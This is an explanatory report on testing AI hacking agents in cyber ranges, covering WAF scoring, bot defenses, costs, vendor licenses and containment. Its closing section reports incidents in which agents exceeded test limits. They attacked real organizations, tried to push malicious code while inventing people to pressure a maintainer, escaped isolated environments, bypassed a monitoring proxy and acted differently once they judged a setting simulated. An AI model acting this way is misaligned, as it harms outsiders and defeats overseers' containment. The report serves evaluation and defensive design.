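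Other labs use Entra ID itself. Semperis' *EntraGoat* adds deliberate account and permission mistakes to a tenant the tester owns, and presents the exercises as capture-the-flag tasks. Elkabas and Nahum, who made it, list goals such as giving an ordinary user the Global Admin role, the most powerful in a tenant. *BadZure*, by the developer mvelazc0, fills a tenant with users, groups and applications and creates up to seven kinds of route to greater privileges. *PurpleCloud*, which the training organization SANS has presented, uses scripts to set up a hybrid identity lab.

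Published tests of AI agents on these cloud labs are hard to find, although AI companies may have run some privately. Such tests would also reveal little about the login unless the testers changed the setup. BadZure supplies the credentials of an account that an attacker is assumed to have taken over, so the agent gets a cloud version of the inside start. Testers could instead withhold those credentials and start the agent at the login page. They would still have to add a second factor and simulated users, and build up a month of login history. They would also need a more expensive license, because BadZure uses only the free features of Entra ID, which exclude most of Microsoft's risk detections.

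## How can a test network include web firewalls and bot defenses?

At many companies, a request has to pass a web application firewall (WAF) and a bot defense before it reaches the login page, so a test network with a realistic login system may still lack these defenses. Testers can add a WAF fairly easily, because good ones are free and run on the testers' own machines. Bot defenses are harder to add, because the most common type classifies requests on servers that only the vendor runs.

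### How a WAF scores a request

Many WAFs use the Core Rule Set (CRS), a free collection of rules for detecting attacks. Volunteers maintain it as a project of OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security. A separate program, such as ModSecurity or Coraza, applies the rules to each request.

As OWASP CRS's *Anomaly Scoring* explains, a match with one of these rules adds points to a running total, the anomaly score, instead of blocking the request immediately. A critical match adds 5 points, an error 4, a warning 3 and a notice 2. Once all the request rules have run, the WAF blocks the request if its score is at least the threshold, which is 5 by default. The WAF also scores the application's reply, with a separate threshold of 4, so it can block a suspicious reply even after letting the request through.

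Administrators choose how many rules to run by setting a paranoia level from 1 to 4. Each level adds stricter rules to those below it. According to OWASP CRS's *Paranoia Levels*, level 1 rarely raises a false alarm, level 2 suits sites that handle real user data, and level 3 offers the security of an online bank. Level 4 detects almost every attack but also flags a lot of legitimate traffic.

The level can determine whether a WAF blocks a harmless request. Suppose testers write a script that requests the staff portal's home page every minute to check that the portal is online. The script uses the portal's IP address instead of a domain name and omits the user agent, the header in which a browser identifies itself. According to Microsoft, whose Azure WAF builds on the CRS, the numeric address counts as a warning and adds 3 points at level 1. The missing user agent counts as a notice and adds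 2 points, but the rule for it belongs to level 2. The request therefore passes at level 1 with 3 points, but the WAF blocks it at level 2, where it scores 5. An AI agent's script could fail for the same reason, and testers who looked only at the outcome might conclude that the WAF had stopped an attack.

The threshold matters as much as the paranoia level. More than 50 CRS rules cover SQL injection, an attack that slips database commands into a request, so a real attempt can easily score 15 or 20. A rarer attack might match only one rule and score 5, and a WAF with a threshold of 10 would never block it, even at a higher paranoia level. The OWASP CRS project therefore recommends a threshold of 5 and criticizes vendors that set a much higher default, naming Cloudflare. In Cloudflare's *OWASP evaluation example*, a request scores 26, enough to trigger a threshold of 25 but not 40. Two tests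 described as using "a WAF with the Core Rule Set" may therefore have used very different filters, and readers need the paranoia level and threshold to compare them.

### Open-source and cloud WAFs

Naxsi, another free WAF, relies much more on an allowlist, a record of what a particular application normally receives. Its rules assign points to characters and words that often appear in attacks, rather than describing known attacks in detail. Naxsi's setup guide shows a rule that gives a double quotation mark 8 points. If the limit is also 8, a customer who quotes someone in a contact form will be blocked unless the administrator has allowed quotation marks in that field.

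Administrators can write these exceptions by hand, but Naxsi recommends generating them in a learning phase. During that phase, the WAF logs most of the requests it would have blocked while people use the site normally, and the administrator turns the false alarms into exceptions. The protection depends on how narrow these exceptions are. Naxsi's documentation therefore goes too far when it claims that an unknown attack pattern cannot circumvent the WAF because it doesn't rely on a list of known attacks. In a test range, the exceptions depend on the traffic the testers supply. A few scripted visits would produce very few exceptions, and so a stricter filter than a company with thousands of customers could use.

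*PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used Naxsi, Coraza, and ModSecurity with the CRS to protect some of its targets. Testers who report using Naxsi should also identify the version, because the original project was archived in 2023 and development continues in a separate copy, according to the hosting company CubePath.

Commercial cloud WAFs use information from outside the customer's own site. Azure's current rules start from a version of the CRS. Microsoft replaces some of the original rules to reduce false alarms and adds others written with its threat intelligence team. Like a cloud identity provider, a cloud WAF can also use data from attacks on other customers, which a free WAF in an isolated range cannot do.

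Cloud WAFs are not always stricter, however. Azure's current rules run at level 1 unless the customer enables more, and Microsoft does not support levels 3 and 4. In *False Negatives, False Positives*, Michela (2025) writes that the CRS team prefers false alarms to missed attacks, unlike most commercial vendors. She contributes to the CRS, so she is not a neutral source, but the default settings at Azure and Cloudflare fit her description. A range with a free WAF could therefore be harder or easier to attack than a company with a commercial one, depending on the settings and the attack.

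Some commercial protections also don't block anything at first. Azure's rules start in detection mode, which logs suspicious requests without blocking them. A separate Azure rule set limits floods of requests by learning what normal traffic looks like, and Microsoft says it blocks nothing during the first 24 hours. Testers therefore have to turn on blocking and, as with a new Entra ID tenant, wait for the learning period to end.

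### Making the WAF the only way in

A WAF usually runs as a reverse proxy, a server that receives requests on behalf of another server and passes on the acceptable ones. OWASP CRS's *CRS Installation* describes a ready-made container that packages the rules, the program that applies them and a web server. Testers set the address of the application it protects, the paranoia level and the thresholds.

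The testers then have to close every other route to the application. In a range, they can put the agent on one part of the network and the staff portal on another, with the WAF as the only machine connected to both. If the portal also accepts direct connections, the agent can bypass the WAF. Zero Energy's router error had a similar effect. With a cloud WAF, the testers have to make the portal refuse any connection that does not come through the vendor.

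Testers can check the controls with three requests. They first try to reach the portal directly from the agent's machine, which should fail. They then send a standard test attack through the WAF, which should block and log it. Finally, they log in as an ordinary employee, which should work. They should repeat all three after rebuilding the range, because a rebuild can restore an old setting.

The proxy should also pass on each visitor's original IP address. Otherwise, every login will seem to come from the WAF, and an identity provider that compares locations cannot tell the agent from the employees.

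The WAF's log can show why a request failed, but the CRS's early blocking option makes the log less complete. With this option on, the WAF can reject a request based on its headers, before inspecting the body. This saves computing time, but the log won't show which other rules the request would have matched. The option is off by default, and testers have good reason to leave it off.

### Tuning the WAF for ordinary traffic

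A newly installed WAF is not yet tuned to the requests its application normally receives. OWASP CRS's *False Positives and Tuning* describes a blog author who submits a headline containing ordinary formatting code. At level 2, the code matches a critical rule and scores 5 points, so the WAF can block the post even though the blogging software handles such code safely. At higher levels, a fresh installation can raise thousands of false alarms, according to netnea's tutorial *Handling False Positives with the OWASP ModSecurity Core Rule Set*.

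When a WAF blocks legitimate requests at a real company, users complain and an administrator writes an exception. OWASP CRS estimates that this tuning could take many weeks at level 4, and warns that a company with a badly tuned WAF may eventually switch it off. A test range has no such users, so testers could run level 4 untuned and report that the agent failed, even though few companies could operate behind such a filter.

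Testers therefore need scripts that do what employees and customers do, such as logging in, searching, uploading files and writing comments. They can raise the paranoia level until the scripts start to fail, then write exceptions until the scripts work again. An exception can be as narrow as one rule for one form field or as broad as removing every rule against SQL injection. Either would get the scripts working, but the broad one would also remove much of the defense, so testers should publish their exceptions along with the other settings. The CRS includes prepared exceptions for WordPress and other popular applications.

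A simulated employee's invented password can also cause trouble if it happens to look like a system command. The WAF may raise a false alarm at every login and write the password to its error log. The employee may then be unable to log in, and an agent that finds the log would get the password through a mistake in the range.

Unfinished tuning can also leave a WAF too weak. One common method starts with a threshold as high as 10,000 and lowers it as the administrator removes false alarms. A WAF left at the starting threshold would run but block almost nothing.

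The CRS can run the rules of a higher level without counting their points. Testers could therefore block at level 1 and log what level 2 would have flagged, to learn about both settings from one run. This works well only until the first request that level 2 would have blocked. An agent facing level 2 would have received an error at that point and might have acted differently, so the rest of the log doesn't reliably show how the attack would have gone.

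A request can pass the WAF and still fail as an attack. Michela describes a report of thousands of requests that contained database commands and got past the CRS. In a trial, changes to four rules at level 2 caught 82% of the sample but also produced false alarms. The team left the rules unchanged, partly because the commands looked like random text that would not have worked on any real system. Testers should therefore record whether the agent achieved anything behind the WAF, as well as how many of its requests got through.

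### Puzzles and background scoring

The two main methods of bot defense, puzzles and background scoring, pose different problems for testers. A puzzle, often called a CAPTCHA, requires the visitor to complete a task, such as picking out the pictures that show a bus, while background scoring requires no action from the visitor.

Google's reCAPTCHA v3 uses background scoring. When a page loads, a Google script in the visitor's browser gathers information about the browser and the visit and obtains a token. The website sends this token to Google's servers and receives a score from 0.0 to 1.0, where a higher score means the visitor is more likely to be a person. Google's *reCAPTCHA v3* suggests starting with a cutoff of 0.5 and adjusting it to the site's own traffic.

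Some products combine the two methods. The "invisible" version of reCAPTCHA v2 first runs a background check and shows a puzzle only if the result is doubtful.

Testers can save puzzles with their answers and use them in an isolated range. This measures whether the agent can solve the puzzles, but it leaves out the vendor's checks on the browser and on the token the browser receives. Testers cannot save background scores this way. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the score exists only when a live provider evaluates a live visit. The vendor also keeps the formula secret, so testers cannot write their own version.

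Vendors supply test keys for automated website testing, but these keys return fixed answers. The test keys in Google's *Frequently Asked Questions* make reCAPTCHA v2 accept every visitor. The keys in Google Cloud's *Frequently Asked Questions* let a developer choose the score that every visitor receives or show everyone a puzzle that nobody can solve. CaptchaFox's *Automated Testing* offers keys that always pass and keys that always fail, and warns that they provide no protection.

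An agent that passes a page with an always-pass key has shown only that it can fill in the form. Some test keys also make the page display a warning about the test key, so the agent can infer that it is probably in a test. But a key that always fails is a useful control. If any visitor gets through while every score is 0.0, the website is ignoring the score or has another way in, and the testers can fix this before they connect the real service.

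### The Broken Gates testbed

*Broken Gates* describes the most complete public testbed for bot defenses. Ousat and colleagues, at Florida International University, built seven web pages, each with a login form and one version of a bot defense. The seven versions were hCaptcha with easy and with hard puzzles, reCAPTCHA v2 with a checkbox and in its invisible version, reCAPTCHA v3, and Cloudflare Turnstile in two modes. Turnstile mainly checks the browser in the background.

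The researchers kept the pages online for more than eight months before the final tests and had people visit them several times a week. They did this because background scoring relies partly on what the vendor has seen before, and a new page might have received unrepresentative scores.

They also measured how common the products were on 350,174 home pages of popular websites. About 10% of the pages loaded at least one of the four. Of these, 67% used reCAPTCHA v3, 25% used reCAPTCHA v2, 5% used Turnstile and 3% used hCaptcha. The true share of sites with a bot defense is probably higher, because many sites load one only on their login or payment pages. But a test with only puzzles would probably miss the most common product, reCAPTCHA v3, which doesn't use them.

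The first experiment tested seven solver services, businesses that solve bot checks for a fee. The researchers made 100 attempts for each combination of service and page where the service offered to handle the page's defense. They counted an attempt as a success only if the defense's vendor accepted the result.

| Defense | Services offering it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| hCaptcha, easy puzzles | 2 of 7 | 100% |
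| hCaptcha, hard puzzles | 2 of 7 | 58% and 100% |
| reCAPTCHA v2, both versions | 7 of 7 | 100% |
| Turnstile, both modes | 6 of 7 | 100% |
| reCAPTCHA v3 | 7 of 7 | 0% to 63%, average 23% |

Ousat and colleagues summarize this as a 100% success rate on puzzles and 23% on reCAPTCHA v3. The contrast is real, but the table does not show that background checks are always stronger. Turnstile also works mainly in the background, yet it accepted every attempt by the six services that offered to solve it. The hard hCaptcha puzzles stopped one service 42% of the time, and the other five did not offer to solve them. The 23% for reCAPTCHA v3 is an average of widely varying results, since three services never passed and one passed in most attempts.

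The second experiment tested browser agents, which use a language model to operate a web browser. The study covered eight agents, and the researchers ran six of them with their default settings. Each agent received a username and password and tried to log in 20 times on each page. The researchers checked the final page themselves instead of trusting the agent's report.

Two of the six agents never got through any of the defenses. Manus tried and failed, while Perplexity's Comet refused to fill in the login forms, citing concerns about bypassing authentication. Comet's zero therefore reflects its safety policy rather than the strength of the defenses. Two other agents had built-in puzzle-solving features, so their results do not measure the language model's ability alone. Only one of the six consistently passed reCAPTCHA v3.

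The researchers then tested four agents with different browser setups and found that whether an agent was accepted depended heavily on its browser and account. On reCAPTCHA v3, the same agent passed either none of its 20 attempts or at least 18, depending on the setup. A report that names only the model and the defense therefore omits the browser and account, which can decide the result. Testers can compare agents fairly by giving them all the same browser and account, but a failure may still reflect that setup.

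Another experiment shows how easily testers could overestimate a defense. The researchers ran two agents with four language models each, making 100 login attempts per combination. The agents completed between 55% and 99% of the logins, depending on the combination. reCAPTCHA v3 accepted every completed login, and all the failures came from agents that failed to submit the form. Testers who counted only successful logins might have wrongly concluded that reCAPTCHA stopped up to 45% of the attempts.

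The testbed has several limits. With 20 attempts, a score of zero does not rule out occasional success, since an agent with a true success rate of 10% would fail 20 times in a row about one time in eight. The pages received a few friendly visits a week, far fewer than a busy company's login page, and Google says reCAPTCHA works best when it has seen many interactions with the site. The experiments with different browser setups covered only desktop Chrome. The language models in the last experiment, which included GPT-4o-mini, were much weaker than the ones AISI tested on Zero Energy. The agents had valid passwords and only had to log in, so the results concern only bot defenses, not the ability to break into a network.

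### Connecting a live bot defense to a range

To include background scoring, testers have to connect the range's web server to the internet. The agent's machine needs a connection too, because the vendor's script runs in the agent's browser and has to contact the vendor from there, but testers can restrict that connection to the vendor's addresses. They also have to check that the vendor's terms allow the experiment, and they cannot prevent the vendor from changing the service between runs.

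The test pages also need some history. Google advises developers to create a separate reCAPTCHA v3 key for testing, but warns that the scores may be inaccurate without real traffic. Eight months is the only waiting period with published results, and the researchers did not test whether a shorter wait would give the same scores. Testers who cannot wait could run the same agents on a new page and an older one to see how much the page's age matters.

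Runs can also affect one another. Google Cloud says a legitimate visitor may be refused for several reasons, including automated traffic from a shared network and heavy automated traffic to the site. A laboratory that runs 20 agents at once from a single internet address could create both conditions. Later attempts might then fail because of earlier ones, and 20 such failures would be much weaker evidence than 20 independent failures. Testers can check for this by spacing out the runs and having a person log in from the same address between them. If the person's score falls during the day, the agents' scores have probably fallen for the same reason.

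## What do these defenses cost to run in a test, and what do their licenses allow?

For a first experiment, the engineers who build the test network will probably cost more than the defenses in it. Some of the defenses' licenses restrict what testers may do to a product or publish about it, even for testers who pay the list price.

### The cost of an experiment

Testers often run several copies of a network at once, so that agents can work in parallel without disturbing one another. The total is then roughly:

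Cost = building labor + copies × (machines × hours × hourly price + licenses) + runs × model tokens per run

The estimate below is for ten copies of a 50-employee network, used for 100 runs over ten days. It uses current list prices for the identity provider and the WAF, and the other figures are assumptions. Three engineers work for five months, the time AISI needed for Zero Energy, at $15,000 a month each. Each copy has 20 machines at $0.10 an hour. Each run uses $168 of tokens, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy.

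A basic version of this network uses the free tier of Entra ID and the free Core Rule Set. A premium version uses Entra ID P2, the tier with risk-based login, and a commercial WAF with bot defense.

Microsoft lists P2 at $10 per user per month with an annual commitment, so ten tenants of 50 users cost $60,000 even though the experiment lasts only ten days. The premium version also needs a month of login history before the runs start. Generating that history by keeping one machine per copy switched on adds $720.

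The WAF is far cheaper. For each copy, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, charges $5 a month for the firewall, $1 for each packaged group of rules and $10 for bot defense. With two rule groups, ten copies cost $170 a month. If each copy receives a million requests that month, request fees add $96, nearly all of it for the more thorough of AWS's two bot defenses. AWS bills separately for the service that connects the firewall to the website.

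| Item | Basic version | Premium version |
|---|---|---|
| Building labor | $225,000 | $225,000 |
| Machines | $4,800 | $5,520 |
| Identity provider | $0 | $60,000 |
| WAF and bot defense | $0 | $266 |
| Model tokens | $16,800 | $16,800 |
| Total | $246,600 | $307,586 |

Labor makes up 91% of the cost of the basic version and 73% of the premium one, assuming five months of engineering work. If the engineers adapted an existing lab such as GOAD in one month, labor would fall to $45,000 and the identity licenses would become the largest cost.

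Tokens become the largest expense when the experiment is repeated, because the network already exists and the licenses last a year. Another 100 runs within that year would cost about $22,000, more than three quarters of it for tokens. At $168 a run, total token spending passes the $60,000 for licenses after 358 runs and the labor bill after 1,340. A study could quickly reach 358 runs. Four defenses that can each be on or off give 16 versions of the network, and running three models ten times each on every version takes 480 runs.

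Testers can also save on licenses by running fewer copies. A single tenant would cost $6,000 a year instead of $60,000, but 100 consecutive runs of 15.4 hours would take 64 days. The runs would also share one login history, so an early agent's failed logins could affect how Entra ID treats a later agent.

The bill can also depend on how many times an agent tries to log in. AWS's extra check for stolen or guessed passwords costs $10 a month plus $1 per thousand login requests after the first 10,000. An agent that submitted a million guesses would add about $990, several times the price of the WAF in the example. Testers who buy this check should set a spending limit or cap the number of logins.

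### Which login policies need a paid tier

Entra ID's free tier includes MFA and single sign-on. According to Redress Compliance's *Microsoft Entra ID pricing in 2026* (2026), a consultancy's guide for Microsoft customers, a company needs the P1 tier, at $7 per user per month, to write its own login policies, which Microsoft calls conditional access. Policies that respond to Microsoft's risk estimate require P2. Both prices rose by $1 on July 1, 2026, so the identity licenses in the example would have cost $54,000 in June.

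Testers could buy P2 for only a few of the 50 employees. Some companies do this for their administrators, so this setup may be realistic. But an agent could then target an employee without P2, and its success would not show that it could get past risk-based login.

Microsoft also offers a free developer subscription to its E5 package, which normally includes P2. According to Microsoft, the subscription comes with 25 user licenses and lasts up to 90 days, with renewal if the customer keeps using it for development. The licenses cover only half the users the example needs, but 90 days is long enough to build up a month of history. Microsoft limits the program mainly to paying Visual Studio subscribers, certain partner companies and customers with its more expensive support contracts. It can also revoke a subscription used for anything other than development, and an experiment on AI hacking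 may not count as development.

Okta's free tenant includes risk-based MFA, which makes it attractive for a small test, but it allows only ten active users and limits the rate of requests. Each tenant also requires a different business email address, and Okta deactivates it after 90 days without a login. The previous free plan allowed 100 monthly active users (Okta, 2021). Okta began shutting down those older tenants on July 18, 2025 (Okta, 2025), so a test built on one would have lost its login system. Okta's cheapest paid plan costs $6 per user per month on an annual contract, according to the price comparison site Toolradar. For the ten copies, that comes to $36,000 a year.

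### Windows evaluation copies and minimum purchases

The example has no line for Windows because Microsoft gives away evaluation copies of its server software. These expire after 180 days, according to Microsoft's *Windows Server 2025* page. A team that installed them at the start of a five-month build would have about a month left when the first agent started. The machines also shut down automatically unless someone activates them over the internet within ten days. Testers who want an isolated range have to connect each machine briefly before they seal the network, and check that a rebuild doesn't restore an unactivated copy.

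Sources disagree about whether testers may reinstall Windows when the 180 days run out. An anonymous user in the Microsoft forum thread *Reinstalling Windows Server Evaluation for learning purposes* (2024) wrote that this violates the terms. But on an event page posted by Pearl-Angeles (2026), the Microsoft employee Artem Pronichkin told a user, "you can reinstall as many times as you need." His answer is newer and comes from the company, but a comment to someone learning at home is not a contract, so a laboratory would do better to get written permission. Pronichkin also suggested pay-as-you-go licensing, which charges only for the time a machine is in use.

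Endpoint protection usually involves a longer commitment. CrowdStrike, a large vendor, sells it in orders for a set quantity and period, which customers can't cancel and normally can't get refunded. Under the August 2026 *End User License Agreement* of Trellix, a competitor, subscriptions renew automatically for the same period unless the customer gives 60 days' notice. Free trials don't solve the problem, because SentinelOne defines an evaluation as one for a customer "who is considering purchase", and CrowdStrike can end a trial at any time, even halfway through a series of runs.

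Bot-defense vendors differ in the commitment they require. AWS requires none upfront, so a laboratory can buy a week of its service. Cloudflare's Pro and Business customers may have only Super Bot Fight Mode, which is simpler than its full Bot Management product, so testers need to check which one their plan includes.

### Bans on publishing results

CrowdStrike's standard terms let customers compare products for internal use but forbid them to "publish any performance data of" its products. Trellix's agreement requires written permission to "publish any performance or benchmark tests or analysis relating to the Software." A laboratory could buy either product and measure how often it stops an agent, but it could not publish the results without the vendor's permission. Leaving out the product's name would make the results less useful and might not avoid the restriction, since neither clause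 makes an exception for unnamed products.

Okta's agreement is less clear. It lists "penetration test results" and "benchmarking and product performance data" as examples of confidential information. But the clause concerns information that one party discloses to the other, so figures that testers produce themselves may fall outside it.

CrowdStrike's terms could prevent the experiment. They limit use to the customer's "own internal information security purposes" and forbid customers to circumvent the product's functions. These terms fit a company checking its own defenses, but they fit much less well when a government institute measures an AI model by having it try to get past the product. Any separate agreement the customer has with CrowdStrike overrides the terms, so a laboratory can try to negotiate one.

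### Rules on testing cloud services

Because an attack on one customer's cloud account can affect other customers, vendors publish rules for security tests. These rules were written for people looking for flaws, so they are awkward to apply to a test of an AI agent.

Microsoft encourages customers to create trial tenants and to test access policies and detection in tenants they own. It prohibits automated testing that generates excessive traffic, and the use of other people's passwords, including leaked ones. It also prohibits "any post-compromise or post-exploit actions", such as moving from one machine to another or extracting stored secrets. Cyber ranges are designed to measure whether an agent can take these steps. Microsoft doesn't say whether the ban applies inside a tester's own tenant. Testers seem to be allowed to attempt logins to their own tenant, but they should ask Microsoft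 before letting an agent continue after the login.

Microsoft may also interrupt an attack in progress, even one that is part of a valid test. The agent would then fail, and testers might credit the login system with stopping it.

AWS lets customers attack their own machines without approval, but it does not permit "security assessments of AWS services themselves." An experiment on a customer's application behind AWS's WAF could count as either, since the experiment is meant to show how well the WAF works. AWS also requires customers to submit a request for red-team exercises, capture-the-flag events and malware testing.

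Cloudflare's rules limit the design of a paired test, which runs the same task with a defense on and with it off. Cloudflare's *Scans and penetration testing policy* tells customers to turn on certain protections before a penetration test, including its own attack signatures, bot defense and rate limits. Testers who switched these off for half the runs would break the policy. They could take Cloudflare out of the network for those runs, but removing all its defenses at once would not show which one mattered. The policy also requires the Core Rule Set (CRS) at paranoia level 4, with a threshold of 25. This unusual combination pairs the strictest rules with five times the threshold the CRS project recommends, so even the runs with defenses on may not resemble an ordinary customer's setup.

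Identity providers' testing rules vary even more. Okta's *Vulnerability Reporting Policy* (2025) directs researchers to trial or developer tenants and prohibits brute force (mass guessing of passwords), which an agent might try without being told to. Auth0, which Okta owns, allows tests only on tenants it has approved. Under Auth0's *Penetration Testing Policy*, the test may run in a preview environment that receives updates sooner, so the agent may face a different version from the one most customers use. Ory requires written approval because a test that looks like a real attack can slow the service for others and take up its security staff's time. One Identity doesn't let customers test its hosted products at all.

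Published tests will therefore tend to cover the vendors with the most permissive rules. Their results may not hold for other vendors' products.

### Bans on sharing machine images

The easiest way to give another laboratory the same test network would be to share machine images, which are saved copies of the computers' disks, including their software and settings. Commercial licenses commonly forbid this. Under the standard contract that AWS (2023) provides for its software marketplace, buyers may not "permit access of any kind to the Licensed Materials to any third party." CrowdStrike allows access only to contractors working on the customer's behalf. Trellix bans distribution, and also bans running its software in a cloud unless the license specifically allows it, which could rule out a test network on rented machines.

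Testers can still share the scripts that build the network, without the commercial software. Another laboratory that uses the scripts then has to buy its own licenses and may receive a newer version of the software, which makes it harder to repeat the test exactly.

### Ways around the restrictions

Open-source products avoid most of these problems. Testers can copy Keycloak and the Core Rule Set, attack them on their own machines, share the images and publish every result. The tests are less realistic, which is acceptable for lockouts or WAF rules but not for risk-based login or background bot scoring.

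Testers may be able to keep the real product in the test by partnering with its vendor. The vendor can permit publication, approve the attack in advance and perhaps supply free licenses. But the laboratory gives up some independence, because a vendor that can refuse permission after seeing the results can suppress bad ones. Testers and the vendor should therefore agree before the first run that the results will be published whatever they are. The vendor could still have time before publication to correct factual errors and fix any flaws the agent finds. If the vendor insists on a veto, testers should tell readers, who might be seeing only the experiments in which its product did well.

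A laboratory can also rent a range from a specialist firm. SpecterOps offers dozens of ready-made scenarios, builds custom ones, and hosts many copies at once. Renting would replace much of the labor in the example with a fee, but the firm's sales page lists no prices. The laboratory would depend on the firm for the settings and perhaps the logs, so it should ask for both and run its own control checks. If several laboratories rent the same scenario, their results are easier to compare, but a mistake in it would affect all of them.

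Renting a test range doesn't remove the license restrictions. CrowdStrike's terms allow customers to use its product only for themselves and their affiliates, and Trellix forbids using its software to provide a service to others. A firm that wanted to include either product in a range it rents out would need its own agreement with the vendor, and the laboratory renting the range would have to check that the agreement allowed it to publish its results.

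## Can AI agents be tested safely against cloud services and live networks?

Testing an AI agent against a real cloud identity provider or background bot scoring requires an internet connection. But that connection can also let the agent reach people and companies that never agreed to take part in the test. This happened at several organizations in 2026. Testers can restrict the connection or replace the vendor's service with an imitation, though either makes the test somewhat less realistic. They can also ask an organization for permission to run the agent on its defended network.

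### AISI's incident

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July evaluation that compared a new cyber range with an existing one. AISI tested seven models in 122 runs. It gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and it disabled the developers' filters against misuse.

In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases human vigilance, rather than a technical barrier,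 had prevented it.

The agents were trying to complete the task and used the connection AISI had given them, without breaking out of the test environment. The task was hard, and in some runs an error in the prompt made it seem impossible within the intended limits. Other agents went beyond the limits even with correct instructions. AISI had not told any of the agents to leave outsiders alone. Its general security monitoring raised an alert on July 28, three days after the behavior began, and staff stopped every run within an hour.

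The open connection also made the results less reliable. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. Because the runs were not independent, nine in 43 is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would behave this way.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, then announced on October 1 in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made three changes and could resume most of its testing. It tightened controls on internet access, which staff must now justify for each evaluation. It added monitoring that can flag or block an action during a run. It also reassessed how it designs evaluations. In August, it had promised to check that agents can solve each task by the intended route.

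That last check is impossible in a range with no planted route, such as Zero Energy. Containment matters even more in such a range because an agent may run out of permitted options. AISI could keep the agents in Zero Energy offline because the range had no cloud identity provider for them to reach.

### Incidents at AI companies

Anthropic found similar cases in its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three among 141,006 runs, and the company later found a fourth. In each one, a Claude model was attempting a capture-the-flag task that Irregular had built. The model's prompt described a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open, and the model broke into real organizations' systems. In one case, Irregular had given a fictional company a name that matched a real web domain. Irregular's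 *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the match to a human oversight. Testers can avoid that mistake by registering the fictional company's domain themselves.

Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to model failures. In September, it concluded instead that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

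An agent in a cyber range connected to a live login service will find a fictional company and invented employees next to a real vendor. Anthropic said it had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved without going outside the exercise's limits.

Clear instructions can help. When Anthropic reran parts of Claude Opus 4.7's attack with added clues that the attack was unauthorized, the model went ahead much less often. But Mythos 5 stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. Australian government guidance published in November, *Securing AI testing environments*, accordingly warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Listing the permitted targets also makes the test slightly less realistic, since a real attacker has to work out which systems belong to the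 company.

In October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued voluntary guidance titled *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). They recommend giving agents only the access they need and telling them the limits of the task. Any necessary network traffic should go through a monitored gateway, with a strict allowlist where possible. Testers should also expect that agents will often find and exploit setup errors.

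Even a correctly configured gateway may fail. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Cybersecurity experts interviewed for *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) argued that the most capable models may need test networks with no outside connection. Such isolation would rule out any test against a live cloud service.

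### Allowing only the vendor's addresses

An allowlist specifies the addresses an agent may contact, and a firewall at the edge of the range blocks everything else. For a test of Entra ID or reCAPTCHA v3, the list would contain only the vendor's addresses. The real service still makes every decision, so the defense loses little realism.

The agent can no longer look things up or download tools. Testers can install tools in advance, but they have to guess which ones it will need, and a run may fail because they guessed wrong. Allowing more sites brings back some of the danger. If AISI had allowed only GitHub, the site where developers share code, its agent could still have submitted malicious code to the open-source project there.

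Even a firewall allowlist with only one vendor does not confine the agent to the testers' own accounts. Entra ID uses the same login addresses for many customers, so an agent that found the email address of someone at an unrelated company could try passwords for that person's account and perhaps lock it. The firewall can check only the address of the service, so it cannot distinguish these attempts from logins to the test tenant.

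### Recording and filtering the traffic

A recording proxy can make that distinction. It sits between the agent and the vendor, decrypts each request, and either forwards or blocks it. Testers can set it to block logins to any account outside their tenant and to stop the run after a certain number of attempts. It also keeps a full record of what the agent sent and how the vendor replied.

However, the vendor now receives a connection from the proxy instead of the agent's browser, so a bot defense that scores connection details may score the proxy's. Testers can estimate the effect by having a person log in with and without the proxy, several times each way, and comparing the scores.

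The agent may also notice the proxy. To decrypt the traffic, testers must make the agent's machine accept their own certificate, a digital document that normally proves a website's identity. During one of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 took unfamiliar but genuine certificates as evidence that it was in a simulation. In a test that uses a proxy, the same inference would be correct, and the agent might take risks that it would avoid on a system it believed to be real.

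The proxy has to be the only way out of the range. In an experiment published in April, AISI used a proxy to hide its identity from an agent, and the agent bypassed the proxy by connecting directly to outside services. AISI also noted that many of its evaluations need outside services it does not control, so disconnecting every test would mean giving up some of those evaluations.

### Replacing the vendor with a local stand-in

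A local stand-in is a program inside the range that answers in the vendor's place. The range then needs no internet connection, and testers can reset the stand-in after every run. It can reproduce redirects, tokens and a simple lockout, but not the vendor's risk scores.

OpenAI moved toward offline testing in October by ending internet access for its frontier models during training, according to *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the replacement as an "offline world". When OpenAI had its strongest models attack the new containment, they found ways out of hardened virtual machines (simulated computers) and new paths to the internet. A stand-in therefore reduces the need for a connection, but testers still have to secure the test range around it.

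A stand-in can also change how the agent behaves. Anthropic built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident and ran several models in it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But the newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to real systems. Newer models are not always more restrained. In simulations that AISI reported in September, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

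Testers could limit the risk by splitting the attack at the login. The agent would first attack the vendor's live login service through an allowlist and a proxy. If it logged in, the testers would cut the connection and let it continue in a sealed range, where a stand-in for the service would accept its session. The live part might take only minutes of a run that lasts many hours. But an agent that later found a second employee's password inside the network could not try it on the real service.

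### A staging copy of a defended network

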